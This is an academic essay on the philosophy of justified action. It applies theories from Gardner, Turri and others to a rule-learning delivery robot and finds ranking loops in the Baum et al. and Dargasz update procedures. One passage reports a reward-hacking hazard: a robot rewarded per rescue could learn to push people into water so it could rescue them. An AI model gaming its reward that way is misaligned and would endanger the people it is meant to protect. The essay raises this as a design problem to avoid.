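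This repair doesn't work for a wicked rule. Suppose a robot has the rule "if a person is on the bridge, push them off". It sees a person and applies the rule correctly. Its belief that somebody is there is true, but that fact doesn't count in favour of pushing anyone, so the robot can't know how to use it as a reason to push. Núñez discusses a similar case as part of an objection to Lord. Caligula intends to torture someone and knows that he can't do it without turning the screws, but out of laziness he never decides to turn them. Núñez thinks Caligula is being irrational, even though he has no reason to torture anyone or to turn the screws, and therefore doubts that Lord can explain every kind of irrationality in terms of reasons. Whether or not that objection succeeds, an agent can follow its aims or rules consistently without having any reason to do what it does.

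In Baum and colleagues' system, the formal procedure for deriving obligations works the same way whether the rules are morally good or bad. If the agent was taught badly, its actions could therefore be unjustified even if it followed its rules strictly.

### Missing facts and missing rules

An agent can fail to rescue a swimmer because it doesn't know that anybody is in the water, or because it has no rule that makes a person in the water a reason for rescue. Learning from correction, as Baum and colleagues design it, addresses only the second kind of failure. When the moral judge objects to an action, the agent adds a rule or changes the priorities among its rules, but the process that labels the morally relevant facts stays the same.

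Suppose the robot's camera detects 80 of every 100 swimmers. A robot with no rule about swimmers will rescue none of them, and a better camera won't help. If the robot learns to rescue every swimmer it detects, and always succeeds, it will save 80. Further corrections about why swimmers matter won't save the other 20, because the robot already has the right rule but doesn't detect those swimmers.

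An automated judge of the kind Baum and colleagues propose may not detect these failures, since it receives the same labels as the agent. A human observer might notice the swimmer and tell the robot that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. But the robot would already have that rule. It might change the rule's priority, but it would still drive past another person in the same blind spot.

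Learning can still help an agent deal with its own ignorance. Suppose there is a swimmer on 1 in 10 crossings, and the camera misses 1 swimmer in 5 but never reports one who isn't there. Out of 1,000 crossings, 100 involve a swimmer, and the camera detects 80 of them. It reports no swimmer on the other 920, but there is a swimmer on 20 of those, or about 2.2%. If the robot has these figures, it has a reason to take a second look even when the camera reports no swimmer, just as Jill has a reason to avoid drugs that might kill John.

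The labels in the bridge world record only whether a fact is present, not how probable it is. The designers could add a label such as "part of the water is out of view", and the judge could then teach the robot to slow down and check. This rule might lead the robot to discover the swimmer, but only because the designers had already made its blind spot a fact it could use.

### Excused or justified

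Objectivists can accept almost everything that perspectivists say about ignorance and still deny that ignorance justifies anyone's actions. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, imagines that Gomez is looking for her wallet and that Chen can help by turning on the light. All Chen's evidence indicates that this is harmless, but somebody has connected the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty innocent people. Graham says that flipping the switch would be wrong but that Chen wouldn't be to blame. He compares this to walking off with somebody else's jacket because it looks exactly like yours. You violate the owner's rights, but if you couldn't have known the jacket wasn't yours, nobody should be indignant with you.

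Graham even thinks that Chen would be blameworthy if she didn't flip the switch, since she believes she could help Gomez without making anyone worse off. An act can therefore be wrong even though the agent would deserve blame for not doing it. By this reasoning, the robot that drives past the hidden swimmer acts wrongly and merely has an excuse, or would have one if it were the sort of thing we blame.

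Perspectivists reply that excuses don't help anyone decide what to do. Kiesewetter points out that separating blame from wrongness leaves open how Jill could be guided to the drug that everyone agrees she should choose. The excuse also fits Jill less well than the person with the wrong jacket. He doesn't know that he is taking somebody else's property, whereas Jill knows that A isn't the best drug and gives it deliberately. If giving A is wrong, she does wrong knowingly, so ignorance is an odd excuse for her.

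Graham answers the point about guidance by arguing that people can use an objective moral theory even when they are uncertain. Suppose a purely selfish person becomes convinced of hedonism, the theory that how well off you are depends only on your pleasures and pains. Hedonism doesn't mention anyone's evidence, but this person can still use it under uncertainty by assigning values to the possible outcomes and applying a reasonable decision theory. Jill could do the same with an objective moral theory, and she would choose drug A. One might object that the decision theory then provides part of the guidance. Graham replies that applying a subjective moral theory also requires some deductive reasoning, so no moral theory guides people entirely by itself.

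This shows how an objectivist could find the right drug, but she would still believe that giving it was wrong. She might reply that a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong is, as well as whether an act is wrong. Drug A is certain to fall short of the best option by 10. Drug B has an even chance of being the best option or falling short by 1,100, so its expected shortfall is 550. The difference is 540, as before, because the best available outcome has the same expected value whichever drug she chooses. Minimizing expected shortfall therefore always gives the same result as maximizing expected value, and an objectivist who reasons this way will make the same choices as a follower of the Prospective View.

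Smith also questions Zimmerman's principle that a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence gives a probability of 0.9998 that objectivism is true. She would still be wise to give the safe drug, although she would almost certainly be acting wrongly. Smith sees no reason why giving it should become unacceptable when the probability reaches 1.

Her other objection applies Zimmerman's argument to his own view. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose one of two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing doesn't have the greatest expectable value. But the worst that could happen if he does nothing is that the patient keeps the tremor and loses the use of a foot, while with either treatment she could lose the use of a hand. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry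 would do nothing, even though he knows that the Prospective View counts this as wrong. Zimmerman's reasoning would then lead us to replace the Prospective View with a rule to avoid the worst outcome, and perhaps that rule with one that requires even less information. Harry's choice is more debatable than Jill's, but the problem is real. Zimmerman (2006) admits that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what to do when she doesn't know what she ought to do.

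The need for guidance shows that a responsible agent needs a standard it can apply to the evidence it has, and objectivists need such a standard too. It doesn't show that this evidence alone determines what the agent ought to do. One could say that Jill ought to give the cure in one sense and the safe drug in another. Kiesewetter and Graham both reject this as an answer to her question, because they think someone deciding what to do is asking a single question. But both verdicts are still useful to someone who has to repair a robot.

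"Excused" is a poor substitute for "justified" in describing the robot that failed to notice the swimmer. An excuse protects someone from blame, so if nobody would blame a delivery robot anyway, calling it excused adds nothing to saying that it acted wrongly. Calling it justified can be informative, but how informative depends on what having a reason requires. On Kiesewetter's account, an engineer who knew that the robot was justified in driving on could leave its rules alone and inspect the camera. On Lord's account, she would also have to check whether the robot had ever learned that swimmers matter.

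## The view that a justified agent must act because of its good reasons

Objectivists and perspectivists disagree about which reasons count, but both can decide whether an action is justified without asking why the agent did it. The corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company can pass either test. Some philosophers and lawyers think she should fail, because an action is justified only if the agent does it for a reason that justifies it.

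### The constable and the wood thief

*Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (J. C. Smith, 1989) describes *R v Dadson* (1850), in which English judges faced a version of this question. Dadson was a constable guarding a copse from which people had stolen wood. A man came out carrying stolen wood, ignored Dadson's calls to stop, and ran. Dadson shot him in the leg because he had no other way to stop him. At the time, it was apparently lawful to wound an escaping felon in order to arrest him, but stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for it. This thief had several, but Dadson didn't know that. The trial judge told the jury that a felony Dadson was unaware of could not justify the shot. The jury convicted him, and the judges who later considered the case agreed.

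Paul Robinson, a criminal lawyer, thinks that the thief's record did justify the shot. His *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996) defends a "deeds" theory, on which a justified act causes the harm that the law prohibits but avoids a greater harm or achieves a greater good. An act can do this regardless of what the agent knew. George Fletcher had already argued against Robinson in *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason* (1975) that people can claim a justification only if they knew the justifying facts and acted on them.

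Robinson would still convict Dadson of an attempt, because Dadson tried to do something that would have been a crime if the facts had been as he supposed. Both sides therefore think Dadson is guilty of something, but they disagree about whether he did something wrong or only tried to.

Another critic of the decision, Glanville Williams, pointed out the apparently absurd consequence that a British soldier who kills an enemy in battle, believing that he is killing his own drill sergeant, would be a murderer. Smith replies that English law defines murder as killing someone "under the Queen's peace", which an enemy soldier is not, so the killing isn't murder. Dadson, by contrast, had done everything in the definition of his offence, so he needed a defence.

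Smith doesn't think that logic settles whether a defence requires knowledge. Suppose a deaf man throws a brick through a window out of spite, unaware that someone behind him is threatening to shoot him unless he throws it. He can't plead duress, because the threat had no effect on him. But a nine-year-old, who is too young to be guilty of a crime in English law, doesn't become guilty by believing that he is ten. Smith supports requiring knowledge in cases like Dadson's, because it is pure chance whether facts unknown to the shooter justify the shot. This is a sensible policy for armed constables, but it concerns whom to convict, and Robinson could share its aim and still say that the deed was justified.

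Dadson's case also combines two questions, whether a justified agent must know the justifying facts and whether it must act because of them. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, Edwards (2025) distinguishes between the justifying facts existing, the agent being aware of them, and those facts explaining why the agent acts. Dadson wasn't aware of the thief's record, so he didn't have that reason. In the terms of Baum and colleagues, his shot was at most justifiable. If he had known about the record but fired only because the thief owed him money, their definition would count the shot as justified. Only someone who requires the agent to act *because of* the justifying reason can object to that result.

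### Gardner's two conditions

In *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner holds that a justified action needs an undefeated reason, meaning one that the reasons against the action don't override, and that the agent must act for that reason. Someone who shoots a harmless man in the reasonable belief that he is an attacker fails the first condition, and Dadson fails the second.

This view is stricter than the "reasons" theory that Robinson usually opposes. *Testing Competing Theories* describes that theory as giving a defence to people who act for the right reason even if they are mistaken about the facts, and reports a study in which the community's views agreed better with the deeds theory. Gardner denies that mistaken people are justified, so results against the reasons theory on that point aren't evidence against his view.

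Gardner rejects the argument that reasons exist to be acted on, so that anyone who acts for some other reason has failed to comply with them. In his view, reasons for action are there to guide actions, and someone who does what they favour has normally complied with them, whatever her motive. But reasons can guide people only by motivating them, so he accepts a principle of rationality that one should always act for some undefeated reason. Following this principle improves our chances of doing what the reasons support.

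He then asks what an agent could gain by citing a reason she didn't act on. Dadson can point to the thief's record, but he must still name an undefeated reason that he did act on. Such a reason would justify the shot by itself, so the record would add nothing. Without one, he has broken the principle even if he cites the record.

The argument moves too quickly from the claim that a principle is good policy to the claim that every act that breaks it is unjustified. Gardner says that principles of rationality depend largely on their instrumental merits, so the point of this one is to get people to do what the reasons support. A constable who follows it will shoot fewer people without justification. If he breaks it and happens to shoot someone he was entitled to shoot, he has reasoned badly but still done the kind of thing the principle is meant to promote. Robinson can therefore accept the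 principle and still hold that the deed was justified.

If Gardner is right, though, a reason against an action counts even if the agent never notices it, while a reason in favour counts only if the agent acts on it. When the robot that carries medicine idles in front of a shadow at the bridge, the delay is a reason against waiting, so its waiting needs a justification. The person on the bridge would provide one if the robot were waiting because of them, but it is waiting because of the shadow, which is no reason to wait. Its waiting is therefore unjustified.

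Gardner doesn't require the agent to deliberate. An agent can act from instinct or habit without weakening the justification, and he thinks people sometimes identify good reasons better if they don't stop to think. The agent also doesn't have to act on every reason in favour of the action, because one undefeated reason is enough.

### Four jurors

Philosophers who study knowledge make a similar distinction about beliefs. You have *propositional* justification for a belief if your reasons support it, even if you don't hold it because of them. Your belief has *doxastic* justification if you hold it on a proper basis. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who have heard the same good evidence that Mr Mansour is guilty. He is, and both believe it. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, and Miss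 Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows he is guilty.

Turri mentions that some philosophers call the two kinds of belief "justifiable" and "justified". Baum and colleagues use the same words but define them differently. The action of the robot with the jammed motor is in the same position as Miss Not's belief. Baum and colleagues count such an action as justified, while the philosophers Turri mentions would call it merely justifiable.

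Turri argues that a belief can fail to be doxastically justified even if you have good reasons for it and hold it because of them, contrary to what many philosophers have thought. Two other jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened to kill the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper reasons that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper thinks so too, but only because she read it in her tea leaves. Both believe he is guilty because of the same evidence, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified.

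Turri gives another case to answer the possible objection that Miss Improper has spoiled good evidence by adding something bad to it. In this case, nothing is added. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these premises alone, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Mr Ponens uses *modus ponens*, the rule that lets you infer q from "if p, then q" and p. Mr Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls *modus profusus*, which lets you infer anything from any two premises, so he could also have used it to conclude that the Spurs would lose. Turri compares people who misuse good reasons to a carpenter who has the finest timber and tools but builds a deck badly.

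A robot could resemble Mr Lacy. Suppose its only rule about people is "if there is a person nearby, wait". When someone is standing on the bridge, the robot waits because that person is there, which is a good reason to wait. The same rule makes it wait when someone is drowning. In the first case it acts on the right fact and does the right thing, but it has no sound way of getting from facts about people to actions.

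Turri suggests that philosophers have explained the two kinds of justification in the wrong order. In his view, you have propositional justification for a belief because you currently have some way of arriving at it that would make it doxastically justified. Miss Improper has propositional justification because she can reason as well as Miss Proper, although she doesn't. In *The priority of propositional justification*, Demircioglu (2019) defends the traditional order. Applied to actions, Turri's proposal supports Lord's view that having a reason requires knowing how to use it.

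### The eye surgeon

Edwards describes a doctor whose mistake resembles Miss Improper's. The doctor performs laser eye surgery to improve a patient's eyesight. She doesn't believe that the patient has consented, but she regards the improvement as a sufficient reason to operate anyway. The patient has in fact consented, so improving the patient's eyesight is an undefeated reason to operate, and it is the reason for which she operates. She satisfies both of Gardner's conditions, although she would have operated without consent.

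Edwards explores an account he calls Excuse+, which gives the opposite verdict. It requires that there is an undefeated reason for the action and that the agent would have had an excuse without that reason. The doctor would have had no excuse if the patient had refused, so she has no justification even though the patient agreed. Now suppose a man rushes at a woman, shouting and waving a samurai sword, and she kills him, reasonably believing that she must. She would have an excuse even if he were harmless. If he was in fact about to kill her, she also has an undefeated reason, and Excuse+ allows that she is justified. Gardner later added a condition of this kind to his original two. Edwards leaves open whether the agent must also act for the undefeated reason.

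Under Excuse+, nobody can have a justification without also satisfying the conditions for an excuse. A court that acquits people who have either one could therefore decide every such case by looking only at how the defendant reasoned. Dadson's jury, for example, wouldn't need to know whether the thief had any convictions.

Andrew Simester, another critic of Gardner's two conditions, gives a case where the agent's reason is too weak. An attacker means to push a woman aside and kill the person behind her. She doesn't know that anyone is behind her, and she kills the attacker just to avoid being pushed. Avoiding the push and saving the other person are together strong enough reasons to justify the killing, so neither is defeated, and she acts for one of them. But she has treated a push as a good enough reason to kill someone. Simester would require the reason she acts for to be sufficient by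 itself. This solves the push case, but not the case of the eye surgeon, whose reason is sufficient because the patient has consented.

### Moral worth

Philosophers ask a similar question about praise. An action has *moral worth* if the agent did the right thing non-accidentally and therefore deserves credit for it. According to Kant, a merchant who is honest to protect his reputation deserves no such credit, because he acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty. Kant says the same of people who help others merely because they enjoy it, since what they enjoy only happens to coincide with what duty requires.

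Acting purely from duty can seem cold, though. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories*, Michael Stocker (1976) imagines that you are in hospital and a friend comes across town to cheer you up. You thank him, but then realise that he came only because he thought it was his duty. You would probably rather he had come because he cares about you.

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly gives an example of someone who deserves moral credit without acting from duty. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that this amounts to stealing. He thinks he ought to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person while travelling with him, and he is responding to Jim's being a person, which is what makes it right to help him, even though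 he doesn't recognise this as the right reason.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), Julia Markovits defends a general principle of this kind: an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. She doesn't require the agent to be reliable. Suppose a fanatical dog lover risks his life to rescue some strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the time. Markovits thinks he still deserves credit for the rescue.

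She seems right, but this doesn't help Mr Lacy. The strangers' danger is a reason to help them, and it moves the dog lover to do so. He would have failed them only because something else would have moved him more. Mr Lacy's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, even when it is true. How an agent would act in other situations is evidence of why it acts as it does in this one, but the fact that it would fail in another situation doesn't always discredit what it did.

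Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King set a higher standard. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Sliwa argues that the agent must care about doing what is right and must know that the action is right. In *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), Johnson King argues that credit requires doing the right thing deliberately. If you respond to the features that make an action right but have no idea that they make it right, you do the right thing by accident. Similarly, a driver who stays below 50 km/h because her radio rattles at higher speeds obeys the speed limit by accident, even though staying below 50 is what makes her driving legal.

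Huck looks rather like this driver, but a rattling radio has nothing to do with the purpose of speed limits, whereas Huck cares about Jim, and returning Jim to slavery would wrong him. It therefore seems too harsh to say that Huck helps him only by accident. The higher standard is more convincing about someone who relies on good advice. If you know from a trustworthy friend that you ought to do something, and you do it because you want to do what is right, Sliwa can give you credit even if you have no idea why it is right. Markovits can't easily do so, because you aren't acting for the reasons that make it right.

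### Acting for a reason as a competence

These accounts rely on the idea of acting *for* a reason, which takes more than having a reason that causes you to act. Donald Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His reason for letting go causes him to let go, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Similarly, a robot might recognise a person as a reason to wait, but halt because the extra computation overloads its controller.

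Susanne Mantel's *Determined by Reasons* (2018) handles such cases by explaining acting for a normative reason as the exercise of a competence with three parts. The agent must be able to recognise the relevant fact, to be motivated by that fact to do what it favours, and to carry out that action. The agent acts for the reason when its action manifests these abilities working together. The overloaded robot recognises the person and may be motivated to wait, but its stillness manifests a fault in its controller rather than these abilities working together.

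The agent needn't also believe that the fact is a reason. Huck can therefore act for the reason that Jim is a person, even though he thinks he is doing wrong. Mantel's account also explains what is wrong with the robot that waits whenever anyone is nearby. Its motivation doesn't follow what the facts favour, since it would wait even if that person were drowning.

It is harder to say how widely a competence must extend. A basketball player who can score from only one spot on the court still shows some skill when she scores from there. Likewise, a robot that responds properly to people on bridges but not on ladders may have a narrow competence that it exercises whenever it waits at a bridge. But a competence that covers only a single bridge at noon is hard to tell apart from a lucky habit.

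### Does permissibility depend on the agent's reasons?

In *Permissibility and Practical Inference* (2005), Matthew Hanser argues that what we assess as permissible or impermissible is somebody's acting for a reason. Thomson and Scanlon, by contrast, say that motives don't affect what is permissible. Hanser compares assessing actions to assessing beliefs. If we ask whether Miss Not is justified in believing that Mansour is guilty, we want to know how she arrived at that belief, and it isn't enough that the evidence supports it. Likewise, an agent moves from certain considerations to an action, and we can ask whether that practical inference is acceptable. By this standard, Thomson's Alfred acts impermissibly when he gives his wife the cure, because he reasons from his wish to kill her.

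But suppose a nurse knows that the bottle contains the cure. She shouldn't stop Alfred, and she should help him if he can't open the bottle. She needs to know whether his wife ought to have the drug, and his murderous reasoning doesn't affect that. Hanser can say that the nurse is assessing her own inference, which is a good one. But it is good partly because there is a decisive reason for Alfred's wife to get the drug, which is all that Thomson meant by saying that he may give it to her.

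Robinson makes a similar argument about the law in *Objective Versus Subjective Justification* (2011). He claims that judging the deed itself gives the correct results for people who resist or assist an agent who is justified without knowing it. If a second constable had known about the thief's convictions and helped Dadson stop him, it would be odd to call that constable an accomplice to a crime.

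Smith would reach the same result without Robinson's theory, by judging the helper on the facts as the helper believed them to be. He would also judge people who resist by what we can reasonably expect of them. Suppose that armed police mistake an innocent man for a dangerous criminal, and he shoots at them because he mistakes them for thugs. Smith thinks that neither side need be guilty, and calls this "a gun-battle without crime or criminal". That seems a fair way to decide whom to punish. But a bystander who knows all the facts can't use it to decide which side to help, and judging the acts themselves is more useful for that purpose.

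### Whether justification is a kind of credit

Gardner argues that being justified is different from having moral worth, even if both require the agent to act for good reasons, because reasons differ in quality as well as strength. Any undefeated reason, even a banal one, can justify an action. But an agent earns credit for her motives only if she acts on a reason that there is some further reason to act on, as when someone tells the truth because it is the truth. Kant's merchant gives the right change to protect his reputation. That is a real and undefeated reason, so he has a justification, if he needs one, but it earns him no moral credit.

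One could object that the merchant's justification is merely prudential, and that a *moral* justification requires a moral reason. This requirement brings being justified closer to deserving praise, but the two still differ. Suppose you hand in a lost phone at the office next door because its owner will need it. You have acted for a moral reason, but you hardly deserve praise. If you had walked ten miles in the rain to hand it in, you would deserve more praise, but you would not be any more justified.

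The dispute about Huck is another reason to separate justification from moral worth. Philosophers disagree about whether he deserves credit for helping Jim, given that he thinks it is wrong. If justification required moral worth, Sliwa and Johnson King would have to say that he wasn't justified in helping Jim either, which is much harder to believe. If the two are separate, they can say that he was justified even though he deserves no credit.

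Separating them also lets us ask whether a robot waited because of the person on the bridge without first deciding whether machines can deserve praise. The conditions for its waiting to be justified, permissible or morally worthy differ as follows.

- On Robinson's deeds theory, the reasons there are must favour waiting, whatever happens inside the agent.
- By the definition of Baum and colleagues, the reasons the agent has must favour waiting. It need not wait because of them.
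- On Gardner's original account, there must be an undefeated reason to wait, and the agent must wait for that reason.
- On Excuse+, as Edwards defines it, there must be an undefeated reason to wait, and the agent must have reasoned well enough to have an excuse if there had been no such reason.
- If Turri's point about beliefs applies to actions, the agent must wait because of a good reason and must also use that reason properly.
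- To act for a reason, according to Mantel, the agent must exercise its abilities to recognise the relevant fact, to be motivated to do what that fact favours, and to do it.
- For the waiting to be permissible, according to Hanser, the agent's practical inference from its reasons to waiting must be acceptable.
- For moral worth, Arpaly and Markovits require the agent to wait for the reasons that make waiting right. Sliwa requires it to care about doing what is right and to know that waiting is right, and Johnson King requires it to do the right thing deliberately.

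## How an agent could learn good reasons from correction

Baum and colleagues design an agent that starts with no moral reasons. It learns them from a moral judge, a person or program that tells the agent when it has breached a duty and why it had that duty. They call an action justified if the agent's reasons favour it overall, so the design needs a method for working out what those reasons favour overall and a method for improving them.

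### Rules with exceptions

The first method comes from the philosopher John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Horty represents reasons with *default rules*, which have the form "if X, then Y" but allow exceptions. "If it's a bird, it can fly" is a default rule, and people keep using it even though they know penguins can't fly. In the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them", the reason is that someone is drowning, and it favours rescuing them.

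A *fixed priority default theory* consists of background facts W, a set of default rules D, and a ranking <, where a < b means that rule b has priority over rule a. The ranking must be a strict partial order, which means that no rule ranks above itself, and if c ranks above b and b ranks above a, then c ranks above a. Two rules therefore cannot each rank above the other, and some pairs may be unranked.

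A *scenario* S is any subset of D, and it represents a set of rules that the agent might act on. Relative to a scenario, a rule is

- *triggered* if W and the conclusions of the rules in S together entail its premise;
- *conflicted* if W and the conclusions of the rules in S together entail that its conclusion is false;
- *defeated* if some triggered rule ranks above it, and W and that rule's conclusion together entail that its own conclusion is false;
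- *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Proper scenarios are the sets of rules that an ideal reasoner could choose. In Horty's general logic, the conclusion of one rule can trigger another rule. In Baum and colleagues' version, premises are facts about the current state and conclusions are types of action, so a rule is triggered whenever the fact in its premise is present.

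In the hard case at the bridge, one person is drowning and another blocks the way. W contains both facts and the fact that the agent can't both wait and rescue. The agent has a waiting rule ("if someone is on the bridge, wait") and a rescue rule ("if someone is drowning, rescue them"), which gives four possible scenarios.

| Scenario | Binding rules if the two are unranked | Proper? | Binding rules if rescue has priority | Proper? |
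|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither rule** | both | no | rescue | no |
| **Waiting only** | waiting | yes | none | no |
| **Rescue only** | rescue | yes | rescue | yes |
| **Both rules** | none | no | none | no |

The scenario with both rules fails because their conclusions together contradict W. A contradiction entails everything, including that each conclusion is false, so both rules are conflicted. The empty scenario fails because it leaves out rules that would bind. If the rules are unranked, the agent could reasonably settle on either one alone. If the rescue rule has priority, it defeats the waiting rule and is the only one left.

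The ranking makes no difference when the agent can follow both rules. If the swimmer is close enough to pull out without stepping onto the bridge, W no longer implies that waiting and rescuing exclude each other, and the only proper scenario contains both rules.

### Learning to put rescue first

The agent finds out which duties conflict by comparing the moves that could begin to fulfil each one. The designers supply this set of moves for each duty in each state. In the hard case, the only move that begins a rescue is going down onto the bridge, and waiting is compatible with every move except that one. The two sets have no move in common, so the agent adds to W that it can't both rescue and wait.

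The whole procedure then runs as follows.

1. The agent starts with no rules and no ranking.
2. In each new state, it reads the labels that list the morally relevant facts and works out which of the duties they trigger can't be fulfilled together.
3. It computes the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. It builds a shield that removes every move incompatible with a duty in the chosen scenario.
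5. Its ordinary policy, which it has learned from rewards for deliveries, chooses among the remaining moves.
6. The judge looks at the state, the labels and the move. If the move breached a duty, the judge reports the duty and the reason for it. Otherwise the judge reports nothing.
7. After a report, the agent adds the rule "if this reason, then this duty", unless it has that rule already. It also ranks the rule above every rule in the scenario it acted on.

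Suppose the robot encounters a drowning person on its first crossing. It has no rules, so the only scenario is the empty one, the shield removes nothing, and the robot drives on with its package. The judge reports that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning, so the robot adds the rescue rule. On its second crossing, it pushes someone off the bridge. The judge reports that it should have waited because somebody was there, so the robot adds the waiting rule. It had not acted on a rule in either case, so it has no basis for ranking one rule above the other.

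On its third crossing, the robot encounters the hard case. It has both rules but no ranking between them, so it chooses one at random. Suppose it chooses waiting and idles. The judge, who thinks that rescue comes first, reports that it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot already has this rule, but now it ranks rescue above waiting. The next time it faces this situation, the only proper scenario contains the rescue rule, and the shield removes every move except going down.

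If the robot had happened to choose rescue on the third crossing, the judge would have had nothing to report, and the two rules would have stayed unranked. The robot would have done what the judge wanted, even though its reasons favoured rescue no more than waiting. This problem is usually short-lived, because a robot with an even chance of choosing to wait each time has at least a 31 in 32 chance of making the mistake, and learning from it, within five such dilemmas.

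The problem is more serious for the robot that idles in front of shadows. The judge's verdict depends on the state, the labels and the move, not on the agent's rules, so this robot won't learn that a person on the bridge is a reason to wait until it has failed to wait for one.

### What the design guarantees

After the third crossing, Baum and colleagues conclude that the robot's future actions are morally justified. They state the condition in their closing sentence: "Under the assumption that the agent learns good reasons". The design guarantees only that the robot conforms to the rules it holds.

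The shield can't remove every move, so the robot always has something it may do. If no move were compatible with all the duties in a scenario, then according to W the agent couldn't fulfil them together. Every rule in that scenario would then be conflicted, so the scenario wouldn't be proper and the robot couldn't have chosen it. A duty that the robot can't start to fulfil is excluded in the same way.

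The guarantee depends on the labels and on the lists of suitable moves, which Baum and colleagues assume the designers provide. Dargasz replaces these lists with trained neural networks. She distinguishes moral *goals*, such as rescuing someone, from moral *constraints*, such as not pushing anyone. If a goal binds, a network trained to achieve it takes control and supplies a single move. If only constraints bind, the robot continues with its delivery while another network filters out risky moves. She proves that the move supplied for a goal also respects every other duty in the chosen scenario, for much the same reason that the shield can't be empty.

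In Dargasz's version, the judge's corrections teach the robot which duty it has, but rewards teach it how to fulfil that duty. She points out that a robot rewarded for each person it rescued would probably learn to push people into the water so that it could rescue them. She therefore gives the reward only when nobody is left in the water. A robot trained on the first reward could have flawless rules and derive the right duty every time, but it would conform to its network's interpretation of that duty, which differs from what people mean by rescuing someone.

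The procedure doesn't check whether the rules are good, so a bad judge could just as easily teach the robot the wicked rule about pushing people off the bridge. In Baum and colleagues' first implementation plan, the judge is a program with a complete set of rules and priorities written by hand, and the robot is supposed to end up with a copy of them. For the robot to learn good reasons, the judge's rules must be valid and the procedure must copy them correctly. Whether a judge has the authority to teach moral rules is a philosophical question, but one can check the copying with logic.

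### A good judge and a circular ranking

The following test of the update rule doesn't come from their paper. Suppose the robot has a siren and has learned three rules. At night, it should keep quiet. If someone is walking towards a hole in the bridge, it should sound the siren. If someone is drowning, it should rescue them. The robot has no ranking of these rules yet. The judge ranks the siren above quiet and rescue above the siren, and never makes a mistake.

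One night, somebody is drowning while somebody else is walking towards the hole. The robot can't both keep quiet and sound the siren, but it can rescue the swimmer either way. It happens to choose quiet and rescue, so it saves the swimmer but the other person falls through the hole. The judge correctly reports that it should have sounded the siren because someone was walking towards the hole. The robot now ranks the siren above both rules it acted on, quiet and rescue.

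A few days later, in daylight, the same two people are in trouble again. This time the robot's battery is too low to power the siren and the rescue arm together. The siren has priority, so the robot sounds it and leaves the swimmer in the water. The judge correctly reports that the robot should have rescued the swimmer, so the robot now ranks rescue above the siren.

The robot now ranks each of these two rules above the other. The next time it can't follow both, each rule defeats the other, so neither binds. The only proper scenario is the empty one, the shield removes nothing, and the robot may drive on with its package. The judge will object, but the robot acted on no rules, so there is no rule for it to rank rescue above. Further correction therefore changes nothing, and because the procedure only adds priorities, the loop is permanent. Before its training, the robot would at least have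 helped one of the two people.

(Baum and colleagues' printed definition says that only rules inside a scenario can have defeaters. If one reads it that way, no scenario is proper once the loop exists, and the robot has nothing to choose from in step 3.)

A robot with only two duties can end up ranking each above the other if it learns one of them at an unlucky moment. Suppose it knows only the rescue rule. A swimmer is diagonally in front of it, so it can get next to them equally quickly by driving onto the bridge or along the shore. It takes the bridge and knocks someone standing there into the water. It could have fulfilled both duties by using the shore, so the judge reports that it should have waited. The robot adds the waiting rule and ranks it above rescue, because rescue was the rule it acted on. In the next dilemma it waits, the judge corrects it, and it ranks rescue above waiting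 as well. This happens in the original bridge world, with the ranking that Baum and colleagues recommend.

They expect inconsistent feedback from human judges, leave the problem for future research, and plan to avoid it at first by automating the judge. But the judge in both examples is consistent. The loop arises because the robot ranks the corrected rule above everything it was acting on, including rules that had nothing to do with the mistake.

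Dargasz uses the same update and adds a step that computes the *transitive closure* of the ranking. If the robot ranks c above b and b above a, it then also ranks c above a. This step can't remove a loop, and in these examples it would make the robot rank each of the two rules above itself. Her trained agent learned to put rescue first, so the loop evidently didn't arise in that run, but nothing in her printed algorithm prevents it. Baum and colleagues say that their update was inspired by *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty (2022). That method may include a safeguard against loops, but neither of the later algorithms does.

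Dargasz also claims that the update guarantees that the agent's reasoning will agree with past feedback whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. The loops are counterexamples, but the claim also fails without them. Suppose the robot can fulfil only one of three duties and the judge favours the third. If the robot chooses the first, the judge's correction makes it rank the third above the first. The second is still unranked, so the robot may choose it next time. It needs another correction before it reliably does what the judge has already told it to do.

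A small change would prevent both loops. After a correction, the robot could rank the rule above only those rules it had acted on that conflicted with it in that case. On the first night, it would rank the siren above quiet and leave rescue's priority unchanged. Suppose the judge ranks all the duties in a single order and conflicts arise only between pairs of duties. If the judge says that one duty should have prevailed over a conflicting one, the judge must rank the first above the second. Every priority the robot adds would then be one of the judge's own, and priorities taken from a single order can't form a loop.

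Conflicts between three duties would still be a problem when a robot can fulfil any two of them but not all three. No single duty then excludes another, so by the definition above, no rule defeats another. Any two of the rules form a proper scenario, and the robot will keep choosing at random however it ranks them.

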